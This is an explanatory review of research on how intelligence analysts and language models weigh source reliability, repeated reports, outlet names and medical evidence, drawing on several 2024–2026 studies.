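Even a carefully assigned 1 can lead to double-counting. Samet explains the number as the probability that a report is true given all other available information, so it already takes the other reports into account. Suppose an analyst raises her forecast because of the shipping agent's report, then raises it again because the clerk's report has a 1. If the clerk's report got its 1 because of the agent's report, she has counted the agent's report twice. The letter doesn't cause this problem because it depends only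 on the source's record.

Irwin and Mandel want to replace the all-purpose scale with guidelines that can be adapted to the situation. Raters would give a numeric probability that the information is accurate. The people who collect information would work with the analysts who use it, and they would re-rate old reports as new information came in. Re-rating would help with copied reports. If the shipping agent turned out to have heard about the booking from the clerk, they would change her rating from 1 to 2.

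Samet had already proposed a single number, the probability that the report is true, with the source's record kept separately. A number means the same in every language, and a computer can use it directly. But he doubted that raters could easily learn to give well-calibrated numbers. Icard has proposed keeping two dimensions but changing what they measure. Each of the nine cells in his grid pairs an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content.

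The old code still has advantages. It takes seconds to read, and a rater who follows the rules has to think about the source and the report separately. It also lets a rater mark either one as unknown, although Samet worried that F and 6 offer an easy way out of a hard case. A single probability would obscure the difference between the two judgments. An analyst who reads "60%" can't tell whether a reliable source sent an implausible report or an unknown source sent a plausible one, and the two call for different follow-up. The best fix is probably to keep the two judgments separate, attach numbers to both, and record which other reports the rater used as confirmation.

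### Describing sources in words

The US intelligence community also has standards under which analysts describe their sources in words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets standards for finished analysis, such as a report for a policymaker. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (Van Gelder, 2019) lists its five main standards: objectivity, political independence, timeliness, use of the available intelligence, and good tradecraft. Tradecraft has nine elements. The first is to describe the quality and credibility of the underlying sources, data and methods, and others are to explain uncertainty and to separate evidence from the analyst's assumptions. Directive 206 covers sourcing, including citations and written descriptions of sources.

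Under these rules, an analyst might write that the news of the replacement drivers comes from a clerk who handles the company's bookings, has usually been right, and has a grievance against her manager. This description covers her access and motives, which a B2 rating leaves out. It also helps readers notice when two reports come from the same office. But nobody can quickly sort a thousand reports by such descriptions, and two analysts may describe the same clerk quite differently.

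Judging whether a report meets the standards is also hard. Evaluators rate reports on a scale, which van Gelder discusses, and write comments to explain their ratings. The document describing the scale does not appear to be public. Researchers asked trained raters to apply the tradecraft standards to hypothetical cases and found that the reliability of individual ratings was poor, even after the raters had practiced rating consistently with one another. The reliability of combined ratings was good to excellent, and the researchers recommend using at least three raters for each report.

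## Experiments with invented sources

If a language model sides with Reuters against an unknown blog, it's hard to tell why. It may have compared the two sources, or it may have learned the fact in training and ignored both. It may also have picked up opinions about Reuters that have little to do with accuracy. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources, so the model can't know either in advance. If its choice then changes when only the source changes, the source must be the reason.

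### Which kinds of source models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which are now well behind the best systems. The researchers took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events, from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. In one pair, Sarah Kim was born in October 1986 according to one record and in August 1987 according to the other. The model was given both records as tables and answered a question about the date by choosing A or B.

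The researchers then added sources of four kinds:

- a government office, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights
- a newspaper, with a typical American title and an invented town
- a private person with a common American name and no Wikipedia page
- a social media user, such as @GrantedMortal7505

The models recognised the intended kind of source at least 98% of the time. When shown no sources, they chose the altered details about as often as the originals, so neither version looked more plausible to them.

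The measure is simple:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute A to the registry and B to a social media user, and the probability rises to 70%. The preference for the registry is the difference, 15 percentage points, which excludes any preference the model already had for the date in A. Many models are also more likely to choose the table in a certain position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

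Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether private people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a record with a named source over one marked "No source available". They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the advantage disappeared, so the models were not just responding to large numbers.

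The experiments gave the models no information about how often any of these sources had been right. Under the Admiralty Code, every source would get an F, meaning that its reliability cannot be judged. The ranking therefore shows only a model's assumptions about each kind of source. It's a sensible default for a date of birth, on which a civil registry should be more reliable than a stranger, but it would be a bad fixed rule. For example, Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They describe the models' ranking without claiming that it is correct.

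### Repeating the weaker source

Repetition is easier to judge because it has a right answer. If the same user posts the same record twice, the second copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate.

To test this, Schuster and colleagues set one government record against a conflicting social media record, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The shift in the table is the average change in source preference from the original one-against-one comparison.

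| Social media side | Average shift | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second user might be an independent source, but naming one above the same table had an effect of only 6.2 points. Printing one user's table twice had an effect of 30 points, although it added no information. The models seem to have responded mostly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people had reported it. The 6.2 points may be about right, since two anonymous accounts with identical records could easily have copied each other, but no assumption about copying can justify 30 points for a duplicate. A warning in the prompt weakened this effect but usually didn't restore the original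 ranking. Fine-tuning one small Gemma model, together with a prompt about credibility, cut it by up to 79%.

This matters for retrieval because a search returns copies of a story as separate documents, as in the arrangement with two identical tables, which influenced the models most.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a similar weakness with short news reports from invented outlets. They asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. Eighty of the claims were false. When a single outlet reported them, Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% and Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21%. When three outlets carried identical text, the figures rose to 71% and 90%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% from one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

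The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had no way to tell them apart. Their mistake was therefore to believe a false claim more because it had been reprinted, rather than to believe it at all.

The number of copies doesn't fully explain the results, though. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models also accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Schuster and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found that repeating a table from a single user was enough to make the model prefer it. Their study used a different format and had the model choose between two records, while the other had it judge one claim. The same model can therefore treat duplicates differently in different set-ups.

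Telling a model that reports are copies can also fail. Metales and colleagues added a note saying that the three reports were reprints of one wire story. The note hardly changed the responses of Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting any of the claims, including the true ones, apparently because it treated the note as a warning against the story. If it had only stopped counting the copies, its acceptance rate would have returned to 64%, the rate for one report.

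### Naming the better source and using it

None of these sources had a track record. Zhang and colleagues gave their invented sources one, and tested 13 models on 500 scenarios with 48 requests each. Every request starts a new conversation, so a model never sees its earlier answers. The requests fall into five tracks:

- Representation (28 requests): can the model find facts in the text, such as which source has the better record?
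- Integration (8): how do source history, evidence quality and shared origin together affect its choice?
- Reliability (2): does the choice change when two sources swap histories?
- Competition (8): do timing, paragraph order, repetition and the number of messengers affect the choice?
- Verified reasoning (2): does the model answer correctly once a trusted record settles the matter?

In one scenario, the model must decide whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer's report supports the upper cabinet and another's supports the lower. Later checks confirmed seven of the first observer's eight earlier reports but only four of the second's. A second version swaps these track records. The effect of the swap is the percentage-point change in how often the model picks the second observer's answer. It is 0 for a model that ignores the track records and 100 for one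 that always follows the observer with the better one.

These are the results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Names the better source | Effect of the history swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 (Moonshot) | 100% | 88.3 points |
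| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 100.0 points |

Nearly all the larger models could name the better source, so that ability cannot explain the very wide spread in the last column. The spread is almost the same in the scenarios where a model named the better source in both versions. Some of the smallest models failed at a more basic step. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, gave a usable answer to only 21% of the requests.

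However, naming the better source is an easier test than it looks. When both sources had the same record, Qwen3.8-27B correctly called them equal less than 2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 41% of the time. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B gave the exact number of correct reports for both sources in only 36% of cases. It may have detected roughly which record looked better, but not by how much. That can't explain the results for GPT-5.4, which got 95% of the individual counts right but still hardly used them.

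Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. The answers mostly agreed with the models' behaviour and were more decisive, but in 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, they favoured the opposite source from the one favoured in the model's behaviour.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that the gap extends beyond judging sources to problems where a model can check the answer for itself. In one set of logic problems, models correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

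### How often a careful reader would switch

Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these conflicts, but a reader who takes the histories at face value can calculate one from the likelihood ratio r/(1 − r), where r is how often a source is right. Kawada and Kellis use the logarithm of this ratio as the weight a rational reader gives a source when there are two possible answers.

The ratio is 0.875/0.125 = 7 for the observer who was right seven times out of eight. It is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the one who was right four times out of eight, so that observer's report doesn't change the odds. If the two cabinets start out equally likely, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the cabinet the better observer reports, a probability of 87.5%. After the swap, they are 7 to 1 in favour of the other cabinet, so this reader switches every time and scores 100 points.

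Eight reports are a small sample. A standard correction adds one success and one failure to each record, which turns 7 of 8 into 8 of 10 and 4 of 8 into 5 of 10. The ratios of successes to failures become 4 and 1. The reader is less confident but still switches, because the observer with the better record remains more likely to be right.

Two details of the scenarios give a stronger reason to switch less often. First, a trusted record shows where the binder was at 10:00, and the question is about 14:00. Suppose the record puts it in the upper cabinet and binders rarely move, so the reader starts at 90% for upper, or odds of 9 to 1. If the better observer reports the lower cabinet, the odds fall to 9 to 7, which still leaves upper at 56%. If the better observer reports the upper cabinet, upper becomes even more likely. The reader therefore picks upper in both versions, and the swap has no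 effect. This happens whenever the starting probability is above 87.5%.

Second, the evidence in the swap test is deliberately poor. In some scenarios, the photograph shows only the first part of the tag. If there is an even chance that it shows a different binder, the better observer's report is right with probability 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.69. Its likelihood ratio drops from 7 to 2.2, so a model that starts with a probability above 69% can reasonably keep its original answer. GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 therefore isn't necessarily better than a lower one.

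This probably doesn't explain the lowest scores. Qwen3.8-27B didn't respond to the swap in any of the 500 scenarios, which include schedules, quantities and other things that change often. It would have needed a strong starting belief in every one of them. Qwen3.5-27B, an older model, shifted by only 0.7 points when the histories changed but by 43.7 points when the paragraphs changed order, which has no bearing on where the binder is. When the researchers restated the facts and added a rule for weighing them, its response to the swap rose above 60 points, which is hard to explain if it had deliberately discounted the histories.

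### When reports share an origin

Zhang and colleagues tested shared origin in two ways. In one, they built up the evidence in steps. A messenger first passed on one original record, then repeated it. Next, a second messenger passed on the same record, and finally they gave the second messenger a separate record. Each figure in the table is the change from the step before, in percentage points.

| Model | Same message repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
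|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

The messengers add no information of their own, so only a separate record should make a difference. GPT-5.4 came very close to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave some weight to repetition alone, while GPT-6 Sol gave less credence to a message when it appeared twice.

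The other test varied shared origin together with source history and evidence quality. Both sources had the same history, either 7 of 8 or 4 of 8. This test produced the contrast between GPT-5.4, at 70.2 points for separate origins, and GPT-6 Sol, at 0.7. Claude Opus 4.7 was at 55.0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model has no single weight for independence and that its response depends on how the evidence is arranged.

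The 0.7-point effect of shared origin may not reflect a failure to recognise copies. Suppose two later reports agree with each other and contradict the 10:00 record. If both sources are right half the time, their reports provide no evidence, whether or not they share an origin. If both are right seven times out of eight, their reports multiply the odds against the 10:00 record by 7 with a shared origin and by 49 with separate ones. This difference changes the reader's choice only if the prior odds in favour of the 10:00 record were between 7 to 1 and 49 to 1. A reader who used the sources' histories perfectly could therefore show almost no effect of origin. GPT-6 Sol fits this description, because in the same test its choices moved by 94.3 points depending on whether the histories were good or poor.

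The same arithmetic makes GPT-5.4's result less impressive. The model responded to separate origins nearly as strongly when both sources were right only half the time. Agreement between two sources that are no more accurate than coin flips provides no evidence, but GPT-5.4 seems to have treated it as corroboration.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked LLMs for probabilities because a choice between two answers can't show how far a belief has moved. Each problem has an exact answer and two sources that make three reports each. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gives the starting probability and how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always identical).

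The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The probabilities assume a prior of 50% and leave out the other source. The last column shows the weight the reports carried in the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model.

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability | Weight in Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
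| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level, giving three reports that always match almost as much weight as three independent ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna erred in the other direction and tended to stay close to the starting probability. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. Out of 2,976 problems, Opus missed the exact answer by more than 0.001 on two and Sol on one. But both reasoned before answering, while the smaller models ran with reasoning switched off, so model size may not explain the difference.

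The near-perfect scores also depended on having the numbers. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead on 998 of the problems, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Both had matched all 998 with the numbers. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since the exact answer relies on figures the models no longer had. But readers of real news don't get a dependence figure either. The models can evidently do the calculation when given the figures, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would notice the copying on their own.

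### Forced choices and artificial text

Most of these experiments make the model choose a side, even though the right answer might be that nobody can tell. Schuster and colleagues repeated their ranking test with a third option, "Can't be answered". When no sources were shown, and the models had no basis for a choice, eight of the 13 still gave that option a probability below 10%. The highest probability was 59%, from a Qwen2.5 model. Adding the option left the ranking of the sources unchanged in 11 of the models.

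The effect of copies also occurs when models aren't forced to choose. When Metales and colleagues let models answer "Unsure", phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

The artificial text is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues wrote 80 of their 500 scenarios in a more natural style. The effect of the history swap on GPT-5.4 was 16.2 points in these scenarios, compared with 6.3 in the tightly controlled ones. Claude Opus 4.7's response to separate origins fell from 55.0 points to 32.1, while GPT-6 Sol still switched every time the histories did. Even the natural versions list each source's past results and identify which messages rest on the same record. A forecaster reading the news would have to find both facts, and a model that uses them well when they are supplied may not look for them.

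No single model represents the rest, either. Kimi-K2.6 relied heavily on histories and much less on origins, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse, so an average over the 13 models would describe neither. Results for one model may not even carry over to its successor, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both come from OpenAI but responded very differently to the history swap.

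## Experiments with real websites and news outlets

Invented sources rule out prior knowledge of the source, but an AI forecaster mostly reads outlets that appeared in its model's training data. Real web pages also differ in many ways at once, including length, tone and how directly they answer the question. To learn what a model responds to, researchers have to separate the effect of an outlet's name from the effect of what it publishes.

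### When the model can't see the source

In an influential early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) showed models passages from real web pages without the sites' names, web addresses or dates. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, covers 238 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they searched Google for pages on both sides and took the passage from each page that best matched the question.

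In each test, a model read one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", then answered the question. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model's answer agreed with it. Suppose a paragraph that calls aspartame dangerous is paired with six that call it safe, and the model sees each pair in both orders. If the model answers "dangerous" in nine of the twelve tests, the paragraph's win rate is 75%.

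The five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now obsolete. In all but GPT-4, paragraphs more similar to the question won much more often. Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question clearly raised the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!"

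The opening sentence contains no evidence, so its effect is clearly an error. The result on references is harder to judge, because a reference that a language model adds on request may not support the claim, and a careful reader who couldn't check it might ignore it too. Some of the paragraphs also only seem to conflict. One says coral snakes live in Africa and another says they live in the southern United States, but both are right about different species.

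Later work has only partly revisited these findings. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reused 100 conflicts from the dataset, had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write short reports based on the conflicting pages, and checked every claim against every page. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Instructions to hedge lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's figure only from 51.3% to 50.2%, and the most detailed instructions raised Qwen3's from 53.9% to 55.8%. The measure is harsh, because it can count "A reports this, B reports that" as two one-sided claims. It also treats all pages as equally reliable, so it can't show whether a model's claims matched the more reliable pages.

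Showing models the name of a source often has a large effect, so the idea that little besides relevance influences them has held up less well.

### Conflicting pages with a known answer

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, used claims that fact-checkers had already judged, so each had a right answer. They collected Google's top ten pages for each of 3,180 claims and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found pages both for and against. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these. In one case, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed about whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over comments by President Macron.

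The resulting dataset, CONFACT, pairs the pages with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias. Ge and colleagues tested three small models and gave each one the five paragraphs most relevant to the claim.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The right answer is "no" for 82% of the 287 confirmed conflicts, so a program that always answers "no" would be 82% accurate. The table therefore shows macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "yes" and "no" claims and would give the same program a score of about 45.

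| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over paragraphs | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Direct answer, low-rated outlets removed | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Direct answer, paragraphs ranked partly by credibility | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Direct answer, with outlet descriptions | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Reasoning first | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
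| Reasoning first, with outlet descriptions | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Majority voting did little better than always answering "no". Ranking by credibility made results worse, probably because a reliable outlet's page may contain little about the claim. Giving the model descriptions of the outlets alongside the paragraphs helped, but only by 0.3 to 4.5 points. Ge and colleagues mention a gain of 10 points for Llama 3.1, but the gain is about 4 at most when the same method is compared with and without outlet information. Adding the descriptions lowered the scores of Qwen2 and Mistral when the prompt also included an instruction to find and ignore misleading passages.

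In a sample of Llama 3.1's mistakes, the model frequently favored several weak sources over a single authoritative one. The ratings also barely helped four researchers who tried 20 of the claims. Their accuracy was 49% without the ratings and 50% with them, and they often answered "unsure". The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that knowing an outlet's general rating may not help much to settle a particular dispute. The claims are also old enough that the models may have learned some of the verdicts in training.

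### Same text, different name

Researchers can isolate the effect of a source's name by keeping the text fixed and changing the label. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled each story with a real outlet, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. It ran similar tests with academic journals and online shops. The models were fairly small, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger of these had strong and mostly similar preferences.

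The models' preferences depended on the subject. They chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and 19% for computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is sensible, since a source's reliability varies with the subject. But the models didn't always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit a model's trust in familiar names.

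If two stories have the same content, a model can judge them only by their labels, so following the label isn't necessarily a mistake. Khan and colleagues therefore also used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. The models picked one of three articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names changed the choices substantially. When right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models still tended to pick the articles with those names.

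Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar effect in citations. They asked five models 1,340 questions about news from 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article to draw on. Their measure is:

citation tilt = (left citations − right citations) / all citations

The tilt was 9.2% for GPT-4o, which means about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. Across models, it ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the outlets' names reduced the tilt but didn't eliminate it, and swapping the names nearly reversed it. GPT-4o could identify an article's political leaning 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone, but only 63.6% from the text alone. Conventional search rankers given the same articles showed almost no tilt.

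*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Claude often cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN but hardly ever Fox News or the *New York Post*. Citation counts alone can't show whether the chatbots trusted the outlets' names or whether the articles they cited were more useful.

### Choosing a worse item from a preferred source

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) studied 12 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in real web searches. The 4,822 requests were for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each search result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list.

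Every model preferred some sources and avoided others. Ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, for example, while half avoided its competitor Expedia. These preferences often outweighed the user's requirements. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of them:

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the model chose the worse item (median) |
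|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The name doesn't explain all of this difference, because the items could also differ in ways that the list of requirements missed. So Song and colleagues swapped the names on pairs of equally suitable items without changing the descriptions. Every model selected an item more often when it had the preferred name, for every type of request. The difference in selection rate was 19 to 65 points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers, although a few of the hotel results could be due to chance.

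### Telling a model to ignore the name

Simple instructions haven't removed these preferences. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet, which had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist sources. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations, and the tilt grew in nearly every case. When Song and colleagues told five models that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price, the preferred shop's share of choices changed by no more than 1.3 points.

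Other instructions worked better. When Song and colleagues told the models that the avoided shop was usually cheap, the preferred shop's share fell by 7 to 23 points. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among sellers on Amazon, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. It seems easier to get a model to consider another factor than to get it to ignore one it already uses.

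Despite these failures, prompts can sometimes reduce a preference. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used an automated method to improve its prompts and reduced the influence of outlet names on tasks such as summarising the news.

### Followers, age and citations

Authority bias means giving a claim more weight than its source's record justifies because of the source's status. Some of the clearest evidence on status comes from tests in which Khan and colleagues replaced the sources' names with credentials. They described news outlets by their age or number of followers, and journals by their H5-index, which is the largest number h such that h of the journal's articles from the past five years have at least h citations each.

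The models consistently favoured journals with a higher H5-index, but were inconsistent about the other credentials. They differed on whether they preferred outlets with more or fewer followers. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between stories. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, although both give the same information.

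Reacting to a source's status doesn't by itself show authority bias, because a journal with a high H5-index may publish better research on average, and these tests didn't measure the sources' accuracy. The inconsistencies are better evidence of a fault, because an outlet's accuracy can't justify treating it differently when only the wording of its age changes.

### Models as raters of news outlets

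Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, instead asked models to rate the outlets themselves. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They then compared the answers with expert ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate outlets on criteria such as accuracy and transparency.

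The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of those unreliable. More than 90% of the models' ratings matched MBFC's for outlets of high or low credibility, but they struggled with outlets of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, and Gemini 52%. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a homepage may not show how an outlet corrects its errors.

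The mistakes also had a political pattern. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. A model could make this mistake by judging an outlet's reliability from its political leaning. Even if that method worked on average, it would be unfair to reliable outlets on the side it penalised.

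Loru and colleagues also asked the models which words on each homepage had determined the rating. Common answers included "Trump", "deep state" and "fake news" for unreliable outlets, and "local news" for reliable ones. This suggests that the models relied on surface cues, but a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its rating. The researchers didn't remove these words to see whether the ratings changed. Homepages also usually show the outlet's name, so the ratings may have been based on what the models had learned in training about the outlet's reputation.

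The published version of the study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), covers six models and adds a controlled experiment with non-expert human raters. It warns that delegating such judgments to models may replace reasoning from standards with pattern matching.

### Track record or deference?

Trusting a familiar name can be a sound inference from the source's good track record or mere deference. Swapping names therefore measures a name's influence without showing how much influence is justified.

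As with invented sources, a forced choice doesn't show how much more a model trusts one source than another. Suppose two outlets contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 88%. The better outlet has only a 55% chance of being right in this case, but a reader who has to choose should still pick it. A model that picks it every time may therefore seem to trust it unconditionally.

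To separate inference from deference, a study needs to test names and content separately and also have some standard for the right choice:

| Study | Changes names on the same text | Also tests with names hidden | Standard for the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | No | Names always hidden | None |
| Ge and colleagues | No, but adds outlet descriptions | No | Fact-checkers' verdicts |
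| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None for the news articles |
| Dai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Yes | User's requirements |
| Loru and colleagues | No | No | Expert ratings of outlets |

Without such a standard, the political tilt in citations is hard to interpret. AllSides rates outlets' political leaning, not their accuracy. Some tilt could be reasonable if the left-leaning outlets in the set by Dai and colleagues were more accurate on average; otherwise, it would be a political bias. Dai and colleagues advise against simply removing the names, because models would then lose a useful sign of credibility.

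Song and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations. They noticed that when a product description gave no price, models sometimes chose the preferred shop because they inferred from its reputation that it would be cheap. To remove that inference, they added the same suitable price to both descriptions. The preferred shop's share of choices fell by 28 points for Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, but by only 2.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose that shop about 94% of the time. Expected prices can't explain the remaining preference, although the shop's reputation for delivery or returns might.

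In another experiment, they tested whether a track record could create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose between products from two invented shops, one of which had the better product in 80% of training examples. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. This preference would be reasonable if the models couldn't compare the products, but they had the descriptions. Preferences for real shops and websites may have a similar origin, since Song and colleagues found that models tended to favour sources whose items met more of the users' requirements.

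## Tests against expert judgments of medical evidence

Medicine offers reference answers for judging evidence, which most experiments with news outlets lack. A Cochrane review records what experts concluded from a set of studies, how certain they were, and which flaws they found in the trials. Researchers can give a model the same question or the same studies and compare its judgments with the experts'.

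### Drawing conclusions from the same studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a benchmark called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of its 284 questions asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model gets the studies the reviewers used and picks one of five answers:

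- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect, if the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion
- insufficient data, if the studies had too little data to analyse

The reviewers' conclusion counts as the right answer. Annotators kept a question only if the studies that reported usable numbers together made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

Of the 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Neither medical training nor extra reasoning reliably helped. For example, DeepSeek V3 beat its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong.

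Some of the low scores come from formatting. Eight models gave no valid answer to more than 40% of the questions, and DeepSeek V3 lost a point because it put asterisks around the word "Lower". But on average, only 58% of the valid answers were right.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They often confused "uncertain effect", meaning the studies are inconclusive, with "no difference", meaning the treatments work about equally well.

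One question concerned pupils who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case. Some schools let them keep attending if they tested negative every day, and others sent them home for ten days. The reviewers could not tell whether the two policies led to different numbers of infections, because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. None of the 24 models got this right. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", mentioned neither problem, and relied on figures for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

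### Do the models lack scepticism?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lack scientific scepticism towards low-quality findings. They point out that the models were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. But the right answer to low-certainty questions is also more often "uncertain effect", which the models rarely choose.

Suppose a model gets 20% of the "uncertain effect" questions right and 70% of the others, whatever the certainty of the evidence. If "uncertain effect" is the answer to 5% of the high-certainty questions and 50% of the very-low-certainty ones, the model's accuracy will be 67.5% on the first group and 45% on the second. The drop would only reflect its trouble with one answer. The cause could be a lack of scepticism, or it could be the prompt, which listed the five answers without defining them. A better test would compare accuracy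 across certainty levels among questions with the same answer, but Polzak and colleagues report accuracy by certainty and by answer separately.

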